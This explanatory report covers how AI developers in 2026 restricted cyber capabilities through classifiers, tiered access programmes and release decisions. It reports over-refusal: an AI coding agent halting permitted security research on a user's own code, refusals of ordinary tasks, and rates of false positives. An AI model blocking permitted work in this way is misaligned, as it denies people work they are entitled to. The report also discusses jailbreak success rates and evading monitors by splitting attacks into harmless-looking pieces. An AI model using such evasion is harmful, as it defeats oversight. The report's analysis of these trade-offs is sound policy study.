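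| High-risk dual use | Some benign uses, but offensive use could do significant harm | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Dual use | Benign uses are common, but some potential for harm remains | Detecting vulnerabilities | Allow |

The boundary is therefore roughly between vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Anthropic applied the same classes to Mythos Preview, but only to monitor the vetted organisations using it, without blocking them.

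The blocks greatly reduce test scores. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's CyberGym score fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, Opus 4.7's fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and both models scored zero on the Firefox test. The effect was weaker on the OSS-Fuzz test, where the model has to find the flaws itself. Opus 4.8 reached the second of five grades, writing outside the program's proper memory, on 18.1% of targets without safeguards and 4.9% with them.

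The requests in these tests are undisguised, so the results don't show how the safeguards would perform against someone trying to get round them. OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests do measure this. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but part of that gap comes from how OpenAI chose its prompts. OpenAI explains in the Astra system card that attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for those models are expected and don't reflect ordinary traffic. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

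A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a five-in-six chance of getting through at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's jailbreak scores leave out the classifiers that also screen requests in the public product. OpenAI's harder test lets the attacker adapt over several turns and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Testers inside and outside the companies have still found ways past such safeguards.

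A developer can also set different limits for different users, which it couldn't do by removing the ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to have adjustable refusals, so that the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. The company has also extended its monitoring to more of those users' activity, which could catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces. The approach depends on OpenAI identifying the right accounts, and it has little information about new ones.

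### The cost to legitimate work

These safeguards also affect work outside security. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some long-running agent tasks and some tasks that don't appear directly related to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops if the monitor for unauthorised behaviour intervenes.

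False alarms are especially disruptive in long tasks because each step is another chance for one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of 500-step tasks. A person asking single questions would hardly notice this error rate, but it could make a coding agent unreliable.

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one such interruption, which an engineer reported in a blog post. He had asked Anthropic's coding agent to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work, although Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on one's own systems. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. This is one person's account, and he doesn't say which Claude model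 he was using.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports complaints that Claude refused to analyse a Windows crash report, remove unwanted software from a television and build anti-cheat protection for a user's own game. These reports are weak evidence about the cyber safeguards because Anthropic had not commented and some refusals seem to come from a separate rule against copying existing games. But Anthropic acknowledges on its *Cyber Verification Program* page that the safeguards may block even approved security professionals from doing work they are allowed to do.

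Measured rates exist, but they measure other things:

- Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas, and the figure leaves out the real-time classifiers, which do the blocking.
- Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports a false-positive rate of 1% for a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. That system covers all kinds of harm and only flags conversations for review. If it blocked them instead, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 interruptions in every million harmless conversations.
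- Beam failed to answer 12.3% of clearly harmless requests in Reflection's own test, which covers 15 kinds of harm and includes many conversations designed to be difficult.

These figures don't measure the share of legitimate security work that a cyber classifier stops. Anthropic compares its models on this without giving numbers, saying that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

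Even an exact false-positive rate could be near zero for a classifier that blocks much of a defender's work. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use. But it deliberately gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, Anthropic may have intended to block a maintainer's request for code that proves a reported bug is real, in which case the block would not count as a false positive.

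Reflection's training results show the same trade-off within a model. During reinforcement learning, the version of Beam being trained for safety became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, and the next stage of training reversed most of both changes. With the same data and method, increasing the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters roughly halved unnecessary refusals, but performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. General capability may therefore make it easier to limit cyber use precisely, though it also makes the limit more necessary.

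### Once the weights are public

Nearly all these limits depend on the developer running the model. Classifiers, account rules and monitoring operate on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them. A developer that later discovers a dangerous skill in an open-weight model can't tighten a classifier or close an account.

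Evaluators of an open-weight model therefore have to test a copy fine-tuned for cyberattacks. If the developer claims that filtering or unlearning has made the model safe, evaluators should also try to restore the removed knowledge, including by putting the missing material in the prompt.

Reflection based its decision to release Beam partly on how its risk compares with that of similar open-weight models. It rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", which means that Beam doesn't materially change the balance between attackers and defenders relative to those models. Stronger open models were already available, so an attacker would gain little from Beam, even if removing its refusals and improving its scaffold raised its score somewhat. An attacker whom a closed model refuses can also switch to an open one, as the engineer did with GLM 5.3.

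The comparison gives much less protection over a series of releases. If each new open model is only slightly better at attacks than the last, the releases can add up to a large difference even though none makes a material difference alone. The comparison also can't justify releasing an open model that is well ahead of the others. Its developer would need to show that the model's cyber ability is low enough for anyone to have, because the developer could not limit who used it after release.

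## How cyber findings have shaped release decisions

In 2026, developers who found that a model was unusually good at attacking software responded in different ways. The table shows who could use each model for ordinary work and who could use it for advanced security work, such as building exploits.

| Release | Ordinary work | Advanced security work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Project Glasswing participants | The same participants |
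| GPT-5.5, April | General users | Vetted defenders |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | General users, as Fable 5 | Approved users, as Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Some security customers, then most paying customers | A few testers, then Daybreak Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The same customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Paying customers | Daybreak Red customers |

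The developer treated the whole model as a cyber system if the same people appear in both columns, and as a general model with one restricted function if the first column has many more people than the second.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic made the strictest decision. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on another machine, left it overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. These engineers are probably better programmers than most criminals, but the result suggested that an attacker could do without a security specialist.

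Anthropic said it set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before models similar in ability to Mythos Preview became widely available, which it expected to happen. People outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview even for work unrelated to hacking, such as a biologist's data analysis, because the same model could break into a browser.

Mythos Preview's general score alone would not have been a reason to withhold it. On the rough estimate given earlier, the model was two and a half months ahead of the general trend, which is a good result for a new flagship.

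Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for general use. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* describes the three levels of access that OpenAI offered in May. The default version had standard safeguards. Verified defenders could get more precise safeguards for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, was for authorised work such as testing a company's defences by attacking them. OpenAI was therefore treating GPT-5.5 as a general model with one restricted function. The model's general score was about a month behind trend and would not have been a cause for concern.

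A week later, gentic.news reported that AISI's results put GPT-5.5 level with the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. The Glasswing participants had a stronger version, so the two companies' release decisions were less inconsistent than those results made them seem. Still, GPT-5.5 was close enough to show that a developer could sell a model of roughly this strength while restricting its cyber functions. AISI's capability scores don't measure how well those restrictions worked.

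In June Anthropic adopted a similar approach, releasing one set of weights under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with hacking blocked, and Mythos 5 had looser safeguards. The underlying model was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, so a fall in danger can't explain why Anthropic changed its approach. More likely, it now had safeguards it was willing to rely on. GPT-5.5 had also reduced the benefit of holding back, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to sell its best model. A rule based on either a general score or a cyber score would have treated Mythos Preview and Fable 5 alike, because neither score measures safeguards.

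Cyber results seem to have affected how tightly Anthropic restricts a model. Opus 5 nearly matches Fable 5 on general score but is weaker at building exploits, and its safeguards trigger less often than those of the updated Fable 5.1. Anthropic would have had no reason to restrict Opus 5 less if it had considered only general scores.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber before it made its release decision. It judged the safeguards good enough for release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that a small group of testers would be the first to get access for advanced security work, followed by defenders in Daybreak Blue.

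Ordinary users also had to wait. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers got the model on the first day, and other paying customers were to follow, except those on the cheapest plan. OpenAI also excluded the free tier. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that many subscribers were frustrated, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for the "messy rollout".

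For a short time, OpenAI treated Astra as a cyber system and gave it first to the people with the most use for its dangerous function. That order makes sense as a way to give defenders a head start, but less sense as protection against misuse, since a subscriber who wanted help with a spreadsheet would have been subject to the public safeguards anyway. A general score would have shown that Astra was a large advance, and a cautious developer might have delayed it for that reason. But OpenAI couldn't have used that score to decide which function to restrict or which customers to admit first.

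In mid-November, OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cyber. Subscribers to several paid plans, including Plus, got both at launch. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for demanding professional and scientific work, and opens with the slides, spreadsheets and documents it can produce.

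OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cybersecurity help than its less capable predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored about 39% on a similar test at launch, so the settings or the set of flaws have probably changed. The outside evidence is less clear. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that AISI placed the new model at the frontier for cyber, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

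Greater ability was only part of the reason for the limits. Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that the company adjusted what both models refuse after finding that they were less resistant to jailbreaks. A model could need a stricter release just because it is easier to jailbreak, even if its cyber score hasn't changed.

As a result, OpenAI's newest general model is a worse security tool for most customers. Infobae reports that the company acknowledges restricting some legitimate vulnerability research, and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security tasks the company permits. Improvements in general capability normally reach every paying customer, but here the safeguards outweighed the improvement in cyber capability.

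General capability scores would have correctly grouped GPT-6.2 Astra with Sol on cyber but missed a difference in AI self-improvement. According to Zvi, Epoch AI's index puts Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's own version of the index shows only a very small gap between Astra and Sol. Sol scored 50.5% on the Chrome test and reached the same cyber threshold as Astra, but only Astra reached OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement.

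AISI's Zero Energy result played no part in the public discussion of the release. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says that AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, but the result appeared on 1 December, about two weeks after customers got the model. The result probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision, because the company had already given the model its highest cyber rating.

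### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI offers separate access to people who need more than the public version allows. In *Expanding Daybreak*, OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and responding to attacks. It reserves Daybreak Red for people whose authorised work includes exploit development or simulated attacks.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November to selected Red customers, best fits the label "cyber system". OpenAI trained and sold it for security work and restricted the whole model. Its general score would have been a poor guide to who should have access, because further security training probably left that score close to GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI had meant Astra for most of its paying customers.

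Before approving a customer for either tier, OpenAI checks their identity and account security and requires a legal statement about how they will use the model. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI added more identity and account requirements with GPT-6 Cyber and that the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

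A restricted release also lets outside specialists find problems while few people have the model. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tried OpenAI's Red models in a mock power plant. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The flaws could expose the settings that determine when a circuit breaker trips. OpenAI said it refined the model's safeguards after the tests.

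What each tier allows can change with each new model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cyber refusals at launch only for the smaller group approved for the Red tier. A defender in the Blue tier who switched to the new model could therefore lose help that the older model had given.

### The case for differential access

*Differential access* means giving defenders more access to a dangerous ability than everyone else. Its proponents argue that blocking an ability for everyone takes it from defenders, while serious attackers can still get it by using open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, stealing a closed model or, in the case of intelligence services, building their own. A blanket ban may therefore leave attackers better equipped than defenders.

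Proponents want developers to restrict access more tightly as a model's cyber abilities become more dangerous. They think a developer should promote a model with modest abilities widely, and should vet and monitor the users of a riskier one, as in Daybreak. For the most dangerous models, it should refuse access by default and admit only a few defenders, which is close to what Anthropic did with Glasswing. The developer can also keep such a model to itself and use it on other people's behalf, for example by attacking a power company's network with permission and reporting the weaknesses.

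A developer choosing which defenders get access has to consider how well each organisation can use and protect the tool, and how many people depend on that organisation. A large software supplier does well on both. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who can run a hacking agent safely, so it may gain more if the developer gives access to the companies that make its software.

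All of this depends on giving defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it to fix flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had spent about a month looking for flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Some of the delay was deliberate, because professional reviewers checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them, to avoid flooding maintainers with doubtful ones.

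Suppose maintainers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. They will have fixed about 34% after four months and about 81% after sixteen. A short head start would then leave most flaws unfixed, and a developer could do more good by speeding up repairs than by holding the model back a little longer.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools meant to go beyond finding flaws and automate the whole process of patching them. Later in the year, the company used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel and prepare patches. The effort cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, also says the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities that OpenAI presented with the model, but ETV Bharat says some fixes were still in progress.

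### Leaks, small defenders and rivals

Vetting is less likely to prevent all misuse as a programme grows. Suppose each approved account has a one in a thousand chance per year of being hijacked or misused. The chance of at least one case in a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and about 95% with 3,000. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it should plan for some accounts to be hijacked or misused. Security keys make hijacking harder but don't stop dishonest members from misusing their own accounts. A bad account does less damage than stolen weights, though, because the developer can monitor and close it.

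Others complain that the programmes shut out too many people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. In November, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of TechCrunch, some security researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

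Whether the complaint is justified depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra with Blue access scored far above the open-weight Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, but it refused to attempt remote attacks, so a weaker model that attempts them is more useful for that work. Tighter rules for GPT-6.2 Astra later strengthened the complaint.

Small organisations don't all need early access to a model themselves, because they benefit when a supplier with access patches software they use. They still have to install the patch, and once it's published it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write working exploits for known flaws that many users hadn't yet patched. If defenders with early access cause a wave of patches, a hospital that updates its computers once a month could temporarily be in more danger than before.

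A restriction also gives defenders little extra time if a rival soon offers the same ability. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, but it had its own safeguards, so its release did not give attackers unrestricted use of the ability Anthropic had withheld. The extra time ends when someone can use the ability without safeguards. Kimi K3 completed one attack on a simulated network in July, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so, but it was much further behind on exploits. Anthropic's restriction may therefore have given defenders only a few extra months against automated network attacks and rather longer against new browser exploits.

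### Restriction as marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview a "watershed moment for security" while withholding details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found. They had good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, but readers had to take most of the claim on trust. Some independent results were less impressive. In curl, for example, the model found a single low-severity flaw. Giving a new model to important companies first is also a good way to win them as customers.

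Anthropic made some of its claims checkable by publishing hashes of various undisclosed findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Even a small change to the document produces a different hash, so readers could tell if Anthropic rewrote a finding afterwards. Anthropic promised to link to each document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had a particular finding in April, but outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was until they see the document.

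Outside tests are better evidence that the danger is real. AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. Irregular concluded that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The restrictions also had disadvantages for the companies. OpenAI annoyed paying subscribers when it launched Astra, and it admitted that GPT-6.2, its new flagship, was less useful than the old one for a whole category of work. A company would be unlikely to choose either outcome as marketing. A real concern about misuse explains these decisions better than a desire for publicity does, though the companies may well have welcomed the publicity. It is still unclear whether each restriction needed to be as broad as it was, and keeping Mythos Preview from biologists is the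 hardest to defend.

### Open weights

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't give security firms one version and everyone else another. But it can give approved defenders a head start by letting them use the model on its own servers months before it publishes the weights.

Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach the ability shown in the Zero Energy test during 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, also solved that test. If Haigh is right, open-weight models will gain this ability between four and sixteen months after closed models did.

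This is one official's estimate, but it fits the little evidence there is. If open models took as long to catch up on Zero Energy as Kimi K3 did on the easier kind of range, an open model would solve it around the turn of the year. But Kimi K3 was unreliable even on the easier range, and its weaker exploit results suggest that open models will take longer to catch up on harder attacks.

Mathur quotes a list from AISI of barriers to real attacks, which includes the developer's safeguards and monitoring. An open-weight model lacks these, and so loses most of the protection that Glasswing, Daybreak and the two versions of Fable 5 were designed to provide. The remaining barriers on the list depend on the organisation under attack.

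Some of those organisations are already struggling. Engadget reported in December that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days, though it didn't say which model the attackers had used. Haigh thinks defenders could detect attacks like those in Zero Energy, but that detection helps only if they react in time. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and take hours instead of days to patch whatever must stay exposed to the internet.
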